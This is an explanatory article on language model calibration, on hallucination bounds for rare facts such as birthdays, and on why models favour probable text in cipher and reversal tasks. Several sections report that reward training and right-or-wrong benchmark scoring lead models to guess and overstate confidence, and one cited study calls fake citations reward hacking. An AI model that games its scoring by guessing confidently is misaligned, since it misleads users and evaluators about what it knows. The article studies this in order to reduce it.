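| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short answer | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
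|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.527 | 0.209 | 0.090 |

An error of 0.947 means that the tuned Qwen3-8B gave the same short answer to a problem almost every time, and that the answer was almost always wrong. The short-answer figures may be somewhat unreliable, because some Qwen models reasoned even when prompted for a single word, and the researchers discarded those responses. But the tuned Qwen models also had errors of about 0.5 when they answered in sentences.

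Among base models that answered without reasoning, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This fits the account, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to get them right. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the result may depend on how researchers measure confidence.

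The researchers also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to produce, straight after the question, the answers that the original model would eventually give. Where this was easy to learn, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on GSM8K. The combinations with both poor predictions and poor calibration were those that used reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences.

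Developers often train image classifiers with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss used for language models, yet some classifiers are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to a difference in when training stops. Developers of classifiers care about the number of errors, and often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. If this is right, calibration depends on reaching a low loss on new data, not just on using cross-entropy.

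*Calibration Across Layers*, by Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, tracks the confidence of several models through their layers on MMLU questions and finds a phase in the later layers that corrects that confidence. This suggests that networks learn specific mechanisms for calibration, but it does not show which part of training produced them.

### Why reward training breaks calibration

Suppose one answer is right on 60% of a set of questions, another is right on the remaining 40%, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If developers then train it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering in those proportions yields an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always giving the first answer yields 0.6. The reward therefore favours a model that gives the same answer every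 time, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

A penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In the optimal solution under this penalty, the odds of the first answer grow by a factor of exp((0.6 − 0.4)/β). If β is 0.1, its probability rises from 60% to 92%, though it is still right only 60% of the time. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) also attribute the damage to a reward that doesn't depend on confidence, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that in one case, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and confidence was high even in wrong answers.

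Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The first two were trained with cross-entropy and were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is consistent with the change of objective having affected calibration, although the data changed as well.

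Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the successive stages of Olmo2's post-training and found that every method worsened the model's calibration on TriviaQA. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change considerably after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. The theory predicts calibration only on text like the training text, and fine-tuning changes that text, so training with cross-entropy is not enough to guarantee calibration.

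Today's commercial models have had extensive post-training, and the same kind of sampling shows that they are overconfident. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on three sets of difficult questions and found calibration errors between 0.17 and 0.67. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of about 84% but was right 48% of the time. The study did not include base versions of the models, so it cannot show how much of the overconfidence post-training caused.

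Rewards can also favour calibration if developers build it in. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, uses the reward z − (c − z)², where c is the confidence that the model writes down and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.36 if it writes 60% and 0.20 if it writes 100%. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which is strictly proper, so it restores the incentive for calibration that a plain reward for correctness lacks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) both note that the written confidence tends to collapse to a handful of values even after such training.

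### Why reasoning breaks it too

Reasoning removes calibration without any change to the model's parameters. In the table, the base version of Qwen3-8B has a calibration error of 0.017 when it gives a short answer and 0.203 when it reasons first. The equivalence theorem still applies, so there must be a correction that would lower the loss on such text. But the model would have to apply the correction from the first token, when it cannot yet predict its answer because it needs the reasoning to reach one.

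The base models were underconfident in this setting. If 25 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 50%. When this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far lower. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. The tuned Qwen3 models in the table were better calibrated with reasoning than without it, so reasoning does not always make calibration worse.

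*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of confidence in a model that reasons: its estimate before reasoning that it will solve the problem, and its estimate afterwards that a particular answer is right. Reward training can affect the two differently. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded an instruction-tuned Qwen model for correct mathematical answers. They then compared its confidence before reasoning on problems it solved and problems it did not. The solved problem had the higher confidence in 59% of pairs before training and 32% after, where guessing would give 50%. The model's confidence over complete solutions was more useful. A vote among the most confident 10% of solutions was right 62.8% of the time, against 57.4% for a vote among all of them. Both tests measure only how well confidence ranks problems or solutions, so a model could do well on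 them and still be overconfident throughout.

Comparing the base model's results with and without reasoning separates the effect of the training objective from the other conditions for calibration. The network, its pretraining and the problems are the same in both cases, and only the style of answer differs. The objective rewards calibration in both styles, but the network is calibrated only when it can predict its own answers in advance.

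### Where the account does not reach

The theory covers confidence measured by sampling, not confidence that a model states in words. When a base model writes "I am 90% sure", the 90 is another predicted token. Training makes the model tend to write it as often as people do in similar contexts, and people's confidence need not match the model's accuracy. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to give a percentage for each possible answer, the calibration errors were between 0.17 and 0.52. The tuned models did even worse, and the percentages they gave were on average 18 points higher when an answer appeared as their own rather than the user's.

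Another limit is that a model calibrated on short answers can become badly miscalibrated over a page of text. If a model matched human text perfectly, its uncertainty about the next token of its own text would equal its loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that this uncertainty instead grows as a model generates more text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same growth in base models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They suggest this happens because a model sometimes generates a rare token, which makes the context unfamiliar and further errors more likely. Scale helps very little with ordinary prose. At the rate they estimate, reducing the calibration error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

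Calibration also depends on the questions. Tan and colleagues had base models score the answers of their tuned versions, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error was 0.03 on TriviaQA but between 0.19 and 0.30 on three other sets of factual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a different quantity, semantic confidence, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it is a reason not to generalise from their four question sets.

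Base models are likely to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because what people write about these topics often differs from the truth. A proof that base models must state some falsehoods also relies on calibration, but there calibration means agreement with the training text.

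## Why models state falsehoods about rare facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

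False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, because a base model tends to repeat misconceptions that are common in its corpus. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model fitted to an error-free corpus will still state falsehoods about certain kinds of fact.

### From writing true statements to recognising them

The proof relates the task of writing true statements to the task of recognising them. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into the valid texts V and the errors E, with |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The training distribution p gives all its probability to V. The model is another distribution, p̂, over the same texts, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to falsehoods:

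err = p̂(E)

Kalai and colleagues call the recognition task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A language model can do this task without further training if we label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this rule labels wrongly. The theorem is

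err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and for a birthday it is about 1/364. The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. δ is zero when the model gives those texts the same total probability as the corpus does. Pretraining should leave δ small, for much the same reason it leaves base models calibrated.

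The bound follows from the two ways the rule can mislabel a text. It labels a falsehood valid only when the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to label a true text an error. Let B be the set of texts at or below the threshold. These mistakes make up p(B)/2 of the test, and twice that is p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to true texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

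Suppose a corpus gives the birthdays of M people, all equally likely to come up, and a model has learned 80% of the dates. For everyone else, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. There are 364M possible errors, so the threshold is 1/(364M). A learned date gets a probability of 1/M, far above the threshold, and each date for anyone else gets 1/(365M), just below it. The rule therefore rejects the true birthdays of the remaining 20% of people, which make up 10% of the test. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

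### Facts that occur only once

The 20% in this example was an assumption. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a method dating back to Alan Turing for estimating such a figure from a corpus. Suppose a corpus mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that birthday. A new mention from the same source should therefore give an unseen birthday about 20% of the time. The share of mentions whose fact appears only once, here 200 out of 1,000, is called the singleton rate.

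If the training text never gives a person's birthday, it provides no evidence for one date over another, and a model's guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The share of birthday facts that appear only once in the text indicates how much the text leaves out. If that share is 20%, a base model that fits the text will still make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays are missing, so it should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The errors don't have to concern the people whose birthdays appear once, since the model may have memorised those dates.

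Kalai and Vempala's result did not cover prompts or abstentions. The later theorem covers both, for facts whose correct answers are random and independent of one another. For birthdays, with a singleton rate sr and N training examples, it states that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the theorem guarantees no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so for large N the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to 20%.

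Most country capitals appear many times in a corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns, so models can learn them too. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts, which follow a rule.

### What the proof does and does not need

The proof treats the model as a distribution over whole texts. It doesn't depend on tokens, their order or the kind of network, so the same bound would apply to a masked diffusion model that fitted the corpus equally well. It also doesn't require errors to build up over a long answer. Kalai and colleagues write that, statistically, the autocomplete view of language models matters no more than the fact that human speakers produce one word at a time. A later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for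 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), puts more emphasis on next-word prediction, but the theorem still holds for any language model.

The proof requires a model that fits the distribution of text. A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it gives every birthday in the corpus a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. If the corpus rarely contains "I don't know", the model's δ is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. A model that wrote only about the 80% of people whose birthdays it had learned would have a δ of 0.2, which is also large enough for the bound to allow an error rate of zero.

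A perfect predictor would match an error-free distribution exactly and would not hallucinate, so low loss does not in itself produce falsehoods. But a finite corpus lacks the facts a model would need to reach the minimum loss. For a birthday that is not in the corpus, the best available prediction assigns equal probability to all 365 days, which gives a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, whatever the date turns out to be. These hallucinations come from density estimation (fitting a probability distribution to data) when the data are too sparse to determine the facts.

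Adding "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve this problem. Like a stated confidence, the phrase would reflect what the writer knew, not what the model has learned. An obituary writer, for example, usually knows when the person was born and so would have no reason to use the phrase.

Some errors have a different source. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found the single D. Invented references are harder to explain. Most publications appear in several places, such as journals, personal pages and other papers' references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are known to invent them. The singleton rate therefore does not explain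 these errors, even if the theorem is consistent with them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### How far the assumptions hold

Kalai and Vempala's bound assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept these assumptions and asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Any model that hallucinates must innovate, since the training data are all true. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, and that a larger corpus does not eliminate hallucination while the model still innovates. Under these assumptions, a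 model that gives up calibration can avoid hallucination only if it also stops making new statements.

The assumption about unseen statements suits birthdays but not arithmetic. The sum 572 + 943 = 1,515 may not appear in a corpus, but a model that has learned to add can give it far more probability than 572 + 943 = 1,516. Many facts lie between these cases. A person's name, for example, is some evidence of their nationality but almost none of their date of birth. The bound is therefore most informative about facts that a model cannot infer. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborates the predicted relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

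Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it would be a very poor model of ordinary text. A post-trained assistant doesn't have to model ordinary text either, so their bound doesn't explain why assistants still make up facts.

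### Why the errors survive post-training

Models often carry signs of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that a model's answers to questions about itself, and its internal activity, help predict whether it is right. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays are a simple example of such a sign. These signs are one objection to any explanation based on missing knowledge, but they do not contradict the bound. Pretraining rewards the model for spreading its probability over the possible dates, not for admitting that it doesn't know. Post-training could teach it to admit this, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

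According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training doesn't fully solve the problem because of how developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score is c if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives it a higher expected score whenever c is above zero. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading instructions an abstention could score lower than a helpful answer that contained hallucinations.

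The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

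Test scores can influence a model because developers use them to choose data, architectures and training methods. Some developers also reward correct answers directly in reinforcement learning, which creates the same incentive to guess. Scoring therefore plausibly contributes to hallucination in today's assistants, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but do not separate the two empirically. Its own experiment compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest replies differ.

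### Changing the score

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 when it is 3.

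Penalizing errors is an old idea that many school examinations have used. The newer part of the proposal is to announce the penalty, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, and to add it to the benchmarks that developers already care about. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the capacity of a lift. No single level of caution is best for every use, but one model can adjust its caution to each use if the penalty is stated.

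To test the incentive, they applied a simple remedy to four models from different companies. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the average score when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. (They implemented the penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining.)

| Model | Accuracy, no remedy | Accuracy, with remedy | Penalised score, no remedy | Penalised score, with remedy |
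|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalised score. The penalised score rose even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to rank the models higher with the remedy than without it. Announcing the penalty also changed the models' behaviour. Without the remedy, GPT-5's penalised score was 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. All four models were still overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the remedy were negative, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so good results under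 an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

Developers can use the same idea in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining in reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. However, a model may learn to abstain every time. If it does, methods that compare several responses to the same prompt have no differences in reward to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse. *I-CALM* (2026) encourages abstention without changing the model's parameters.

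Some scoring is changing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, revised its widely followed Intelligence Index. One of its tests, AA-Omniscience, now contributes 10% of the total score for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

### Search, and the rates in 2026

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on its training corpus. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5 Thinking reached 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, which is close to the highest score possible because around 3% of the test's items are faulty. Search thus removes most of the errors on questions whose answers are easy to find. Kalai and colleagues reply that some questions have no findable answer, and that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails. Their argument about scoring applies to models with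 or without tools.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models guess when they lack an answer. Its benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, so it depends on what a model does when it fails rather than how often it fails.

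Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models in November 2025 had net scores only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then led with 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It answered 54% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%. For June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

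The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses a revised and generally harder set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore answer about 12% incorrectly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Developers pretrain all these models to predict text, so a spread this wide suggests that pretraining doesn't determine whether an assistant guesses or abstains. Size doesn't determine it either, since LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters but its hallucination rate of 8% is among the lowest on the leaderboard.

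## Why models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text

In a test by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures but only 23% of the least frequently mentioned, a gap that missing facts can explain. GPT-4 was also better at reversing a list of words when the result was an ordinary sentence. Missing facts can't explain that difference, because reversing a list requires no facts about the world and the procedure is the same whatever the words are.

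### Predicting errors from the training problem

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them later, so we would expect the birds to have good spatial memory. In experiments, they do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

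The approach also predicts weaknesses, which tend to appear when a system does a job other than the one that shaped it. The mammalian body plan evolved for life on four legs, so walking upright strains the human back. Language models start out as statistical predictors of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected probability to affect their accuracy even on tasks with a single right answer. They predicted higher accuracy when that answer is a probable piece of text and when the task is common in the training text, with a smaller benefit from a probable input. These predictions are about which tasks are harder and don't imply that any are impossible.

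### How a strong prior outweighs weak evidence

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx". McCoy and colleagues used this shift to encipher the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" and asked GPT-4 to decode it. GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." With a shift of 13, it decoded the same sentence perfectly.

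The wrong answer is partly based on the cipher text. It has the right number of words and the right first letter, its first four words have the right lengths, and the fourth word is correct. The fifth word, "prepared", has eight letters but should have seven, since a shift cipher doesn't change the length of a word. From there on, the answer is good English with little connection to the input.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

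p(answer | input) ∝ p(input | answer) · p(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, p(input | answer), measures how well an answer fits the cipher text. The prior, p(answer), is the answer's probability as a piece of text, regardless of the cipher text. Only one answer fits the cipher text, so a model that had mastered the cipher would give every other answer a likelihood of zero, and the prior would make no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives several answers a likelihood above zero, so the prior affects which one it outputs.

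Another test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy", while "own" would become "bja". Suppose the model treats the cipher text as 50 times as likely if the word is "owl" as if it is "own", but "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of such a sentence. The odds are then 10,000/50, or 200 to 1, in favour of "own", which is what GPT-4 wrote. If the model decoded the cipher accurately enough to raise the 50 to a million, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl".

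Relying on the prior lowers the loss on ordinary text. If these numbers reflect the corpus, a model this uncertain will be right 200 times out of 201 when it chooses "own". It fails here because the experimenters chose a sentence that hardly anyone would write. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes a prior and a likelihood separately, not that the model does so itself.

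### The experiments on GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks in 2023. Several of the tasks used 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices. The researchers made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in each altered sentence to make an improbable set. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

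The table gives GPT-4's accuracy at the two extremes. In Pig Latin, a children's code, the speaker moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". For the acronym task, the answers were common and rare words, not sentences.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
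| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of a list of words | 76% | 67% |

The swapping result is harder to interpret than the counting result because improbable answers in the swapping task also came with improbable inputs. GPT-4's accuracy at counting the words in a list had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often the correct number appears in web text, and of 0.70 with the size of the number. It could count 30 letters correctly and then answer 30 for a list of 29.

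The models' errors are further evidence for the Bayesian account. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of the ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one, such as "own" to "owl". Both models restored the plausible sentence more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". These quotations hardly depend on the input, so they have to come from the prior.

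The prior also depends on the rest of the prompt. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is usually a much rarer word than "decision", but not in a text that begins with instructions for a cipher.

Improbable inputs lowered accuracy less than improbable outputs did. When GPT-4 enciphered sentences with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for improbable ones. Input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversing sentences, translating them into Pig Latin or forming acronyms. It had a large effect on accuracy at giving people's birthdays, because a model can't work out a birthday from a name.

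When a cipher shifts each letter by 13 places, enciphering and deciphering are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when it turned gibberish into ordinary English, the more probable text, and 21% of the time when it did the reverse.

### Common and rare versions of a task

People on internet forums hide spoilers and puzzle solutions by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In C4, a large collection of web text, this shift is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 and over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, because explanations of ciphers use them as examples. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the ordinary sentences encoded with each of these three shifts, but less than 3% with any other. Its accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1, 2% for a shift of 2 and 76% for a shift of 3.

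The same pattern appears even between variants of Pig Latin, which differ only in whether they add "-way", "-yay", "-hay" or another syllable to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common variant and 23% into a rare one. It also formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3% from the second letters.

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's accuracy was 80% when sorting alphabetically and 32% when sorting in reverse. Sorting numbers provides a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, so sorting backwards is not harder for the model in general.

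One exception is that GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents than C4 does. They had no access to that text, so they estimated all their frequencies from public collections.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

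If the prior matters because the model is uncertain about the input, a model that works through a problem step by step should depend on the prior less. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* by having GPT-4 decode single words in a shift cipher one letter at a time. Reasoning raised its average accuracy to 32%, from almost zero at most shifts. But accuracy still ranged from 26% for nonsense words such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for common words such as "mariner".

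The written steps show how the prior affects the answer. A model might decode four letters as S, T, A and Z, then answer "STAY", which fixes the error if the Z was a mistake but introduces one if it was correct. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 of 100 improbable words, but then gave a different, wrong answer for 14 of those 21. For 100 probable words, it made letter mistakes in 74 and still gave the right answer for 34 of those.

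OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, which adds a second objective to next-token prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on an early version, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher was 47% for the least probable sentences and 92% for the most probable. In all four tasks they tried, the model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

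The effect of task frequency was much smaller. On the original tests, o1-preview was about as accurate on rare versions as on common ones, though its scores may have been too high for a difference to show. The difference reappeared on harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded probable sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but did better with 13 when the sentences were less probable.

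A model can use far more reasoning tokens on one task than on another even when its accuracy on both is almost the same. The model formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms correctly, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. It also used far more on the rarer cipher. In each of the other three pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens on both.

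Tests from 2025 gave similar results, but with weaker controls. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o 25 enciphered texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words at each shift. With a shift of 3, it decoded 100% of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% and 32%. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the enciphered forms of common words. That is plausible for a shift of 3, but less so for 9, which is rare in web text.

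They also tried two reasoning models. QwQ-32B often rejected its decoded text because it was nonsense, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also questioned whether the text made sense on the single example they tried, but decoded it correctly. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* reports that DeepSeek-R1 (2025) spent 673 seconds on a cipher whose shift varies from letter to letter, then gave the readable but wrong answer "MESSAGE IS HI". That answer has 11 letters, but the cipher text had 12.

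*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models decode familiar quotations, such as lines from Shakespeare, and invented private records. When each letter was shifted by 13 places, DeepSeek-R1 decoded 85% of the quotations and 58% of the records, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 91% and 87%. The records contain more names and numbers than the quotations, so probability may not be the only cause of the gap. But some errors do look as if the model favored more probable text. In one case, a model decoded a record of a sergeant in a homicide department as a record of a manager in a finance department.

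No one seems to have published a repeat of McCoy and colleagues' controlled tests on models newer than early 2025, so the size of the effect in today's models is unknown. The original tasks may now be too easy for accuracy to measure it, as some already were for o1-preview.

### Other explanations

Tokenisation could make ciphers and acronyms difficult, as it did with the question about the Ds in DEEPSEEK. But GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 single-token words correctly, and Prabhakar and colleagues used only seven-letter words that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into two tokens. Tokenisation may lower overall accuracy on these tasks, but it doesn't readily explain why accuracy depends on the probability of the answer.

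Limited computation explains more of GPT-4's errors when it decodes shift ciphers step by step. Its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered as the shift approached 25. Prabhakar and colleagues infer that the model moves each letter the shorter way round the alphabet and risks an error at each place. However, accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest on that account. Their statistical analysis found that the number of places moved, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer had separate effects. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic.

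Given these findings, limited computation is still compatible with the Bayesian account. Mistakes in the computation create uncertainty about the answer, and the prior then determines which wrong answers the model tends to give.

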